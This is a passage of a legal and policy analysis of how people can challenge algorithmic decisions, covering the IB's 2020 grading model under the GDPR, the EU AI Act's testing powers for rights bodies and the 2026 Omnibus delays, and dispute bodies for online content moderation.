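The IB had until 21 August to respond. On 17 August it announced that it would adjust some grades and lower none. The British government abandoned Ofqual's A-level grades the same day, so it is hard to tell how much the Norwegian notice contributed to the IB's decision. A student group told Tes in September that about 20,000 candidates were still unhappy. The group's figure doesn't measure how many had received the wrong grade.

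The IB's lawyers denied any breach of the GDPR. They also argued that Datatilsynet was the wrong authority, according to *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", an organisation with offices in the EEA answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main office there, while one with no EEA office answers to the authority in every country where it serves people. Datatilsynet treated the IB's headquarters in Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, as responsible for the grades, so it applied the second rule. The lawyers pointed to the IB's office in Cardiff, which would have made Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) the lead authority, since EU rules applied in Britain until the end of 2020.

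DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Norway* describes an exception that lets another authority act when an infringement occurs on its territory or substantially affects people only there. Norway would have struggled to meet the second condition, because the IB had graded students everywhere with the same model. The shared model would also have made an order covering only Norwegians awkward to carry out. Information Rights and Wrongs suggested that if the IB regraded only the Norwegian students, authorities across Europe would presumably have to investigate as well.

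The lawyers had a reasonable argument if staff in Cardiff really decided how to award grades. But accepting it would have delayed the case, and the students could not wait because universities were about to start teaching. According to Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2020*, cross-border cases take considerably longer than domestic ones. The lead authority must investigate and then circulate a draft decision, to which the other authorities can object. The ICO said only that it was in contact with the IB and with its Norwegian colleagues.

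The case appears to have ended without a final order from either authority. In December 2020 Mishcon de Reya (2020) announced that it was acting for a group of students and had written to ask the IB to reconsider their grades. The firm complained that the IB's second method was also opaque and effectively ignored teachers' predictions.

Brexit took the ICO out of the one-stop shop on 1 January 2021, according to a statement by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2020). After that, a main office in Cardiff could not make the ICO the lead authority for students in the EEA. Datatilsynet could probably have acted alone, unless the IB's Dutch office counted as its main one in the EEA. By then, new grades would have come too late for the places universities had filled in the autumn.

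### Whether a predicted grade can be inaccurate

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. People can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, a right known as rectification. A grade attached to a named student is clearly personal data, but it is much less clear what would make a predicted grade inaccurate, because there is no exam result to compare it with.

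The EU Court of Justice had considered a similar difficulty in *YS* (2014). Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see an internal document in which an official analysed their cases. The judges held that facts about the applicants, such as their names and nationalities, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. Applicants could check and correct the facts, but could not use rectification to dispute how the official had applied the law to those facts. The judges thought that extending access to the analysis would turn a privacy law into a law on access to government documents.

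Under this limit, Ruth Hall, the housing applicant in the earlier example, could have the $60 payroll error corrected but could not use rectification to dispute the four-week rule that cost her the allowance.

In *Nowak* (2017), Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The judges held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he could not use the right of rectification to correct his wrong answers afterwards. Whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which they were collected. Exam answers are meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, so mistakes are part of the record. The script would be inaccurate if, for example, staff had mixed it up with someone else's, or if the comments did not accurately record what the examiner thought.

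Cyndecka cites *Nowak* as confirmation that the accuracy principle covers academic assessment. *Nowak* does confirm this, but the judges' examples were all failures of record-keeping, and none involved an examiner who correctly recorded a harsh or foolish opinion. By analogy, the IB could say that a grade of 5 was accurate because its model had produced a 5.

Datatilsynet's best reply also relies on the purpose test. The purpose of a diploma grade is to show universities what a particular student has achieved. If the IB lowered a grade because of what other students did, the grade no longer served that purpose, even if staff copied it correctly from the model to the certificate. The mixed-up script in *Nowak* is fairly similar, since there too a candidate's result would depend on someone else's work.

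Staff who discover a mixed-up exam script can look for the right one, but in 2020 the IB had no true exam grade to find. Datatilsynet could show that the model used the wrong kind of evidence, but not that a student's 5 should have been a 6.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then researchers at Oxford, objected to this line of cases in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Organisations increasingly judge people on inferences about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, rather than on facts people have supplied. If the law lets people correct the facts but not the conclusions drawn from them, they have least protection where the consequences may be greatest. The Court of Justice left bad assessments to other laws and complaint procedures, but Wachter and Mittelstadt pointed out that these may not exist, especially when a private company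 makes the assessment.

They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy, damage reputations, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data was an acceptable basis for it and why the inference was relevant to the decision, and show that its data and methods were accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

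The IB would have had to do much more under this proposal. It could have run its model on the students of 2019, who had sat real exams, and reported how often the predicted grade matched the actual one. Separate figures for small classes and new schools would have shown whether the model was less accurate for them. The IB would also have had to justify using other students' results at all, and testing the model could not have provided that justification.

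The main difficulty is who should decide what is reasonable. Suppose the test on 2019 students had found that 75 per cent of grades matched exactly and nearly all the rest were one grade out. A statistician could check those figures, but could not say whether they were good enough to decide who goes to medical school. A data protection authority that set the threshold would be making education policy, which is a good reason to prefer an education regulator where one has power over the organisation. Norwegian IB students had no such regulator, so the objection to a data protection authority setting the threshold is weaker in their case.

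### The right to contest a decision

The proposed right is not law, but Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

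Whether Article 22 covered the IB's grades depended on what people did after the model produced them. Cyndecka argues that the article still applied even though teachers had predicted grades, because the predictions were inputs and the model calculated the result. It would have made a difference if a person had reviewed each result and could take other factors into account. Ofqual argued that its A-level grades were not automated decisions because people had been involved, an argument Privacy Kit mocked. According to PrivSec Report, the ICO was still making enquiries about Ofqual's model after the government had dropped it.

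The Court of Justice closed one way around Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighed her data, arguing that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain the decision, and it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

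The same reasoning could apply to exam grades. If a university makes an offer conditional on 38 points, an admissions officer who withdraws it because the student scored 36 is drawing strongly on the IB's calculation. On that reasoning, the IB could not avoid Article 22 merely because the university made the final decision.

People need to know how a decision was made to contest it effectively. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company could instead tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

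For an IB student, such an explanation might say that the same coursework and prediction would have earned a 6 at a school with a stronger record. The student would then know what to complain about, without needing the equation. (The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems.)

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The judges held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a blanket rule that trade secrets come first. This division of work is sensible because the company can still protect a real secret from its competitors but no longer decides whether the secret outweighs the customer's rights.

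### The British rules since 2025

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* distinguishes the law's accuracy principle from statistical accuracy, two ideas that were conflated in the Norwegian case. The principle applies to a system's outputs as well as its inputs, but an organisation can comply with it even if its system is sometimes wrong.

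The guidance treats many outputs as statistically informed guesses. Organisations should label them as such in their records and note where they came from. If an organisation presents an output as a prediction, it is not inaccurate merely because it turns out wrong, so the right of rectification may not apply. Poor statistical accuracy can still make the processing unfair.

On this approach, the IB's strongest defence would have been to say plainly that its grades were estimates. It issued them as ordinary diploma grades, which supports Datatilsynet's complaint. Adding "estimated partly from your school's past results" to the certificate might have corrected the inaccuracy, but it would have been a poor remedy because the student would still have missed the university's offer. Fairness was therefore a better basis than accuracy for ordering new grades.

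The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change the accuracy principle, but it replaced Article 22 in Britain with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they have a lawful basis, tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, so an organisation could not avoid the rules just by having someone glance at the output.

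A British exam board could therefore use a model like the IB's more easily than before, since a school's past results are not sensitive data in this sense. The students' protection would depend mostly on the quality of the human review. British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but need not follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after the Brexit transition ended.

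### Which orders an authority can make

A data protection authority can order an organisation to stop processing data. Datatilsynet did this in 2020 with Smittestopp, a Norwegian contact-tracing app that collected people's locations. After Datatilsynet gave notice of a temporary ban, the public health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. In December the institute released a less intrusive version. This remedy is less suitable for exams, because a ban on the IB's grades in July 2020 might have left students with no results to show universities.

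Such orders are also open to appeal. In another case that year, Norway's privacy appeals board overturned Datatilsynet's ban on Spekter, a survey tool used in schools, because it found that the council concerned had a legal basis for using it. The Court of Justice held in a separate *SCHUFA* judgment in 2023 that courts must be able to fully review an authority's binding decision on a complaint, so they need not defer to its view of the facts or the law.

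Correcting an input is equally straightforward. If a clerk had entered a coursework mark of 12 as 21, the authority could order the IB to fix the error, and the IB would then have to consider whether the grade should change. An authority can also enforce the right to human reconsideration where Article 22 applies. Reconsideration is useful only if the reviewer has the power to change the grade and looks at the student's work, since running the model again would produce the same grade.

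Datatilsynet's proposed order went further and would have required the IB to grade everyone again without relying on the model it had used. The GDPR lets authorities order an organisation to bring its processing into line with the law in a specified manner, which seems a sufficient basis for such an order if the original method was unfair. No court has ruled on the proposal, though, and the IB would certainly have argued that the authority was dictating how to assess students.

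An order to replace the output is the most doubtful kind. The GDPR lets authorities order rectification, and a grade is personal data, so there is an argument for such an order on a literal reading. But *YS* and *Nowak* both weigh against using rectification to substitute a new assessment, and an authority would first have to know what the right grade was. Datatilsynet could work out from the IB's own description that other students' results should not count against a chemistry student, but it would have needed someone who could mark chemistry to decide between a 5 and a 6.

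## The EU AI Act: rights bodies that must ask another authority to run the tests

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies product-safety rules to AI systems, gives non-specialist bodies that protect fundamental rights a way to get technical help. These bodies, which include data protection authorities, equality bodies and ombudsmen, can ask for a system's documents. If the documents don't show whether the system has infringed anyone's rights, they can request a technical test, which a different authority must organise. Courts and tribunals still decide individual disputes. Most of these arrangements will have little practical effect until December 2027, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

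### From a rejected application to a test

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a program to screen applicants for store manager jobs. A software company trained the program on recruiters' past ratings of CVs. It scores each CV from 0 to 100, and the chain rejects anyone below 60. Clara Weiss, who took 18 months off work to look after her baby, scores 54. She complains to the national equality body, which has already heard from several other women with career breaks.

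The Act calls the software company the provider and the supermarket the deployer. The Act's Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the provider will have to document the tool's design, data and testing once the high-risk rules apply. The equality body can obtain these documents under Article 77 by sending a request to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That authority must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* requires them to be in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

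Suppose they show that the tool agreed with experienced recruiters on 91 per cent of CVs, and that replacing a man's name with a woman's left the score unchanged. The recruiters may themselves have marked people down for career breaks, and nobody tested for that, so the equality body still can't tell whether the tool discriminates.

The equality body can then make a reasoned request for testing. The market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and with the equality body's "close involvement". This matters because a competent engineer might just repeat the name swap and find nothing. The equality body is more likely to know that career breaks often lead to sex discrimination, and to ask for a test of how the system treats them instead.

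The engineers write 1,000 pairs of CVs with the same qualifications and total experience, but one CV in each pair shows an 18-month career break. The tool passes 600 of the CVs without a break and 400 of those with one, so a break cuts an applicant's chance of passing by a third. According to the chain's records, 30 per cent of female applicants and 5 per cent of male applicants have taken such a break. If men and women are otherwise equally qualified, the tool will pass 54 per cent of the women and 59 per cent of the men. Someone who saw only those two totals might think the gap was trivial and miss the effect of career breaks.

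The test cannot show whether this is unlawful. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The chain might argue that managers need recent experience, and the equality body has to assess that argument. Depending on national law, the body may then issue an opinion, make a binding decision or support Weiss in court.

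In court, the test would help Weiss considerably, because once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The judges would also need to know what happened in her own case. If her CV scores 63 without the break, then the break kept her out of the next round, but a recruiter might still have preferred someone else for the job. Whether she would have been hired affects her compensation, and the judges can't determine that by testing the tool.

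### What the market surveillance authority can inspect and order

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the authority's main powers, which are to monitor systems remotely, obtain documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. Under Article 74 of the Act, the authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements and has already found that documents, data and tests were not enough. This order makes sense for the hiring tool, because testing it on 1,000 pairs of CVs would show more about how it treats career breaks than reading the trained model's code would.

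Under Article 79, an authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must also inform and cooperate with the relevant rights bodies. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on the national market.

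The software company would probably break the Act if it had never examined its training data for bias. But it could examine the data, document everything properly and still sell a tool that penalises career breaks. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still threaten people's rights. After consulting the relevant rights body, the market surveillance authority must require the operator to remove the risk, and the provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

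This is a valuable safeguard against assuming that a system is legal because it conforms to its specification, but it requires a product regulator to make a difficult judgement about rights. The regulator must consult the equality body but need not follow its advice. If the regulator decided that the tool's treatment of career breaks was harmless, the equality body would have to rely on its own powers under equality law.

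None of these orders would reopen Weiss's application, and any fine would go to the state.

Article 74(8) requires governments to have systems used in policing, border control, the courts and elections supervised by a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Market surveillance must "in no way affect" the independence of judges or interfere with their judicial work. An authority could therefore test a program that helps judges research the law, and order its provider to fix it, but could not revise a judgment because the judge had relied on the program.

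### What the applicant can ask for herself

Under Article 85, Weiss can complain to the market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think someone has broken the Act. So can a trade union or a rival software company. The authority must take complaints into account when it decides what to investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to rule on her rejection. It might reasonably combine her complaint with 40 others and investigate the tool a year later.

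*Article 86* gives Weiss a right to an explanation from the supermarket. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The supermarket might have to tell Weiss that it rejected her because of her score, and that her career break lowered the score.

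That would be useful evidence, but the supermarket could give a clear explanation and still leave the rejection in place. Neither article gives Weiss an appeal on the merits. To challenge the rejection, she would have to use equality law or, if no person was meaningfully involved, the GDPR right to contest an automated decision.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The Act's high-risk rules for recruitment tools were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for all uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law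 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 74, 79, 82, 85 or 86, which have formally applied since August 2026. But several concern only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposal, took the position that no system counts as high-risk until that rule applies. Article 86 could therefore be in force but have no practical effect. The same reasoning seems to apply to testing under Article 77.

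| Provision | Changed by the Omnibus? | Use against a hiring tool in December 2026, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Documents for rights bodies, Article 77(1) | Yes | Available, but providers need not yet keep the high-risk documentation |
| Testing for rights bodies, Article 77(3) | No | None until December 2027 |
| Inspections and corrective orders, Articles 74 and 79 | No | Limited to rules already in force, such as the bans on certain practices |
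| Compliant but risky systems, Article 82 | No | None until December 2027 |
| Complaints, Article 85 | No | Available for breaches of rules already in force |
| Explanations, Article 86 | No | None until December 2027 |

Weiss can sue for discrimination in the meantime and may be able to get an explanation under the GDPR. The equality body can use whatever investigative powers national law gives it.

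Even after December 2027, many tools may escape the new duties. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one copy of a system before that date, it can keep supplying the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those intended for private companies, such as supermarkets, have no such deadline. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that this encourages companies to get their products onto the market early. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that opposed the whole amending law, but this criticism follows from the law's text. It is also unclear how much a company could retrain a hiring model before regulators treated it as a new design.

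A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that its system does only a minor task and poses no significant risk. The Commission had proposed that such providers no longer register in a public database. Legislators kept the registration duty but removed some of the required details. According to EDRi, providers no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. A tool that scores individual job applicants should not qualify for the exemption, but the missing details will make it harder for an equality body to notice a provider that claims it wrongly.

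The change to Article 77 caused the most direct dispute with rights bodies. The original wording, still on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, let them request documentation on Annex III systems and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now go through that authority, which has to provide access "without undue delay". In return, their access is no longer limited to high-risk systems and covers any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act. The testing power still covers only high-risk systems.

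The Omnibus also makes it harder to work out which authority to ask. If the same company, or group of companies, makes both a general-purpose AI model and the hiring tool built on it, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the provider under the Act. National authorities still supervise a supermarket that only uses the tool. In a case like Weiss's, the equality body might need technical documents from the AI Office and records of actual applications from a national regulator. In its presentation, the Commission said that the AI Office would have the same duties to cooperate with rights bodies as a national authority.

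### Many bodies can ask, but fewer can answer

Governments had until 2 November 2024 to list the bodies entitled to use Article 77. Italy missed the deadline, according to Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) found that 25 of the 27 member states had named 210 bodies in total by May 2025.

The listed bodies do very different kinds of work. Ireland lists nine. Austria's list includes its ombudsman board, its data protection authority and bodies for media supervision and election observation. Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, a government page, explains that designation gives a body a right to information, but no duty to use that right and no new mandate. A consumer protection authority, for example, could not start investigating employers just because it was on the list.

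Governments have been slower to set up the authorities that must answer these requests, which they had to designate by August 2025. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) counted only five countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point and three more that were awaiting a final national decision. Some of the others may have appointed authorities without completing the notification, but the forum reported that several had appointed none.

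The five contact points include Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre and an Irish government minister. They may pass requests to other authorities, but an agency that mainly deals with computer attacks might well give low priority to a dispute about career breaks.

The Act does not require rights bodies to have their own technical staff. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), one of the nine Irish bodies, asked for stable funding to match the new work. Its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) pointed out that separate EU directives require governments to give equality bodies adequate human, technical and financial resources. For comparison, the European Commission estimated in December 2025 that supervising the systems it proposed to transfer to the AI Office would take 53 more full-time staff there, or 117 across the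 member states if they kept the work.

No rights body appears to have used the testing power yet, and on the Commission's reading none could have. In the draft EU guidance that IHREC commented on, "close involvement" meant consulting the rights body on the test plan, keeping in contact during the test and sharing detailed results. A "reasonable time" depended on the case's urgency and complexity and on the market surveillance authority's capacity.

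IHREC wanted involvement at every stage, maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks. It was right to object to the reference to capacity, which would give an understaffed authority longer to respond, no matter how many people the system was harming.

It also proposed a useful definition of insufficient documentation, covering files that lacked, for example, the origin of the data, the results of monitoring after launch or error rates for groups protected by equality law. IHREC argued that a file its staff could not understand was insufficient too. This is a fair reading, since the law provides for documentation in accessible language, although asking for a clearer version would often be quicker than organising a test.

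### A file that could not answer an ombudsman's questions

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, gives an idea of how often such requests might be necessary. It examined Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations.

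The city describes Avola in a public register of algorithms. The register listed only "Yes" for the assessments of Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, meaning the city had done them, and gave no findings. One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The staff were more interested in what happened to citizens than in diagrams of the system.

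The city then let the researchers read the full fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but very little that an outsider could check. The assessment mentioned "legal tests" before launch but did not describe what the testers had done. The city was not tracking an error rate, and the official who completed the form had answered a question about error measures by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

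The researchers used this material to work out how Avola's safeguards might fail. In one scenario, the city rejects a citizen's complaint and the citizen turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the program applies the law. The city hands over the assessment, but the ombudsman cannot use it to examine the legal rules in the program and may be unable to answer the complaint. No ombudsman investigated Avola in the study, and the researchers looked at only one system. But the file did have gaps, which would have hindered any investigator who had nothing else to work from.

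Technical testing may not be the best response. Avola applies written rules, so the ombudsman's lawyers could compare those rules with the welfare statute, as anyone could have done with Robodebt. They would need the rules and a few worked examples, which the assessment did not contain. Testing matters much more for a trained model such as the supermarket's, which has no equivalent list of rules to read.

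Avola may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and is not meant to cover those that only execute rules written by people. The boundary is uncertain, because the Omnibus includes expert systems among the types of AI that independent assessors may examine. Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's accounts would almost certainly have fallen outside the Act. Article 77 gives an ombudsman no powers over such programs, so the office has to rely on its ordinary powers to demand documents.

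### Should rights bodies depend on another authority?

The best argument for the split is that people who can test AI systems are scarce. More than 200 rights bodies could hardly all hire them, and most would need them only occasionally. Equinet (2023), the European network of equality bodies, also asked for its members to be able to rely on technical assistance from supervisors whenever a system's documentation was unclear.

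A single point of access also saves work, because without one the software company might receive separate requests from several Irish bodies about the same tool. IHREC opposed giving market surveillance authorities control over access to documents, but it also warned of duplicate requests and suggested a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation. The EDPB and EDPS, which represent data protection supervisors at EU level, supported the aim of simplifying cooperation between rights bodies and market surveillance authorities.

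Confidentiality is a weaker argument. Limiting the number of people who handle source code and training data is reasonable, and an equality body can use a test result without seeing either. But Article 77 also requires rights bodies to keep what they obtain confidential, so the equality body could have a report proving that the tool penalises career breaks and be unsure whether it may show the report to Weiss. IHREC suggested asking a court for directions in such disputes. The court could then decide how much to disclose, as the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

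The main objection is that the equality body loses control of its investigation. Equinet and ENNHRI, its counterpart for human rights institutions, warned of delays, filtered information and dependence on the other authority's capacity and willingness to act. Their joint statement reached the Dutch Senate with the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). They also argued that the change could conflict with a 2024 directive that requires governments to give equality bodies effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination.

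Legislators partly addressed this in the final text of the Omnibus, which preserves any power a rights body already has under other EU or national law to request information directly from companies. The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* correctly says that the new procedure reduces rights bodies' powers, but the loss will vary from country to country. An equality body with strong investigative powers can still request information directly from the supermarket, while one that was depending on the AI Act for access now has to wait for the market surveillance authority.

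Delay could seriously harm a case like Weiss's. In Ireland, for example, a person normally has six months to bring an employment discrimination claim, although a tribunal may extend this to twelve. If the authority took three months to obtain the documents and another six to organise a test, she would have to start her case without the best evidence or risk losing the right to bring it.

On balance, it makes sense to share testing but not to route every request for documents through another authority. An equality body does not need a laboratory to read a file, and it knows best what it needs to learn from it. It could write directly to the provider and send the market surveillance authority a copy of the request, much as the original text allowed.

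The testing power also needs a deadline. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a provider, the Omnibus gives the office four months to say whether it will. When an equality body asks for a test, the only time limit is a "reasonable time". Legislators could apply the same four-month limit to these requests, and let the equality body commission its own test if the authority missed it. Equality bodies would need funding only for the tests the authority failed to organise.

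## Online content moderation: regulators examine the system and separate bodies decide on posts

Under the EU's AI Act, an equality body can take part in a technical test. Laws on online platforms separate examining systems from judging individual cases more strictly, largely because there are too many cases for courts to hear. Platforms rely heavily on software to remove posts and suspend accounts. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that by February 2026, EU users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and had won around 30 per cent of the time.

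Facebook removed a picture posted by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, even though the photographer had blurred both nipples, as the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, required. In December 2025 the photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, which told Meta that it had been wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act created this route, which has no equivalent in Britain's Online Safety Act.

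### What Ofcom does with a complaint

A photographer in Britain would have to start with Facebook's complaints procedure. If that failed, the photographer could complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, but Ofcom cannot investigate an individual complaint or order a platform to restore a post, according to its *Online safety super-complaints* (2026). Ofcom would add the complaint to its data on emerging problems. The photographer could also sue Meta for breach of contract if the removal broke Meta's own terms, but few people would pay a lawyer to recover one picture.

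Ofcom's *Online safety* (2023), published when the Act became law, explains that the regulator's job is to make sure platforms have suitable systems and processes, whereas in television and radio it also judges content. The difference is justified because a regulator that ruled on individual posts would have great power over what people may lawfully say, and more cases than it could handle. Ofcom can fine a platform whose systems fall short, but the fine would not restore a photograph the platform had wrongly removed.

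Since January 2026, organisations have been able to bring Ofcom evidence of a wider problem in a "super-complaint". The complaint must concern a feature of a service, or a company's conduct, that creates a material risk of significant harm or significantly restricts free expression. An association of photographers could argue, for example, that Facebook's filter regularly removes pictures that comply with Meta's rules. Because the complaint concerns a single company, the association would also have to show that the complaint was particularly important or that the problem affected a particularly large number of people. It might submit 500 removed photographs and Meta's replies in a form Ofcom could verify.

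Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation is eligible and then usually 90 days to respond, although it can pause the time limit while it waits for information. The eligibility test may be the association's biggest obstacle. An organisation must represent users or the public, act independently of the platforms, and routinely contribute to public discussion of online safety as an expert. The consumer group Which? objected that a charity for older people might discover a serious problem without having published anything on online safety. In its *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), Ofcom replied that legislation had set the criteria and that every organisation must meet all of them. Organisations that don't qualify can still write to Ofcom informally.

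If the super-complaint succeeded, Ofcom would publish a response to the association and might take action against Meta, but it could not order Meta to restore any of the 500 pictures.

### One photograph under the EU's rules

Under the Digital Services Act, Meta had to tell the Czech photographer why it had removed the picture and how to challenge the removal. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not rely on software alone to decide a complaint, and it must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint is justified. Facebook defines "without undue delay" as within 72 hours, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

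Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. According to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei's *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026), there were eleven such bodies by September 2026. All were free to users, and the platform paid whether it won or lost. A platform must engage with these bodies in good faith but does not have to follow their rulings.

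Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the photographer's case and explains the centre's procedure. Staff first check that they can handle the dispute, then ask the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, they may rule for the user by default. If the platform sends it, they decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes on human rights grounds. They found that the photographer's blurred picture complied with Meta's nudity rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

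This mainly tests conformity to the platform's own rules. The centre does not handle disputes about whether content is illegal, and it would do little for a photographer who thought Meta's nudity rule itself was unreasonable.

The photographer was free to take that question to court at any stage, and only a court could have ordered Meta to restore the picture. But suing over one photograph makes little financial sense in either Prague or London, so for most users the non-binding ruling is the last realistic step.

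### What the dispute bodies have decided

Appeals Centre Europe has published figures for two twelve-month periods that overlap by six months. The later figures come from its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) and The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*.

| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
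| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | More than 19,600 |
| Decisions issued | More than 10,200 | More than 16,800 |
| Decided on the content | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Won by the user by default | 7,378 | About 10,000 |
| Platform overturned, where staff saw the content | 59% | 74% |

In the later period the centre also closed 1,950 disputes in the platform's favour because they fell outside Article 21. Users won about four in five of all the decisions, counting defaults. But in most of those wins nobody at the centre had seen the post, so the ruling showed only that the platform had failed to send it.

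Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. In the earlier period, Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Meta and other platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension. Google, which owns YouTube, supplied two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the later period.

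The centre overturned 93 per cent of the YouTube decisions it reviewed, more than for any other platform. Because of the missing content, this figure must come almost entirely from posts that YouTube had declined to remove, which staff could review by following the link, without YouTube's help. The figure therefore does not show how well YouTube decides what to take down.

The mix of cases also changed between the two periods. The centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025 and found that platforms had wrongly left up 86 per cent of about 1,000 reported scam posts. None of these overturn rates measures how often a platform makes errors overall.

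User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has had similar difficulties. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues), written by staff of User Rights and of Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, reviews the 2025 figures from five bodies. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases. But of the cases in which it needed the platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66 per cent on the basis that information was missing, nearly always in the user's favour.

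Some platforms comply far more often than others. According to Eder and colleagues, the content ended up as User Rights had recommended in 64.9 per cent of cases overall, but in nearly 90 per cent of cases for TikTok and about 13 per cent for Meta. These figures overstate compliance because they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok, 53 per cent against LinkedIn and less than 7 per cent against Meta's platforms.

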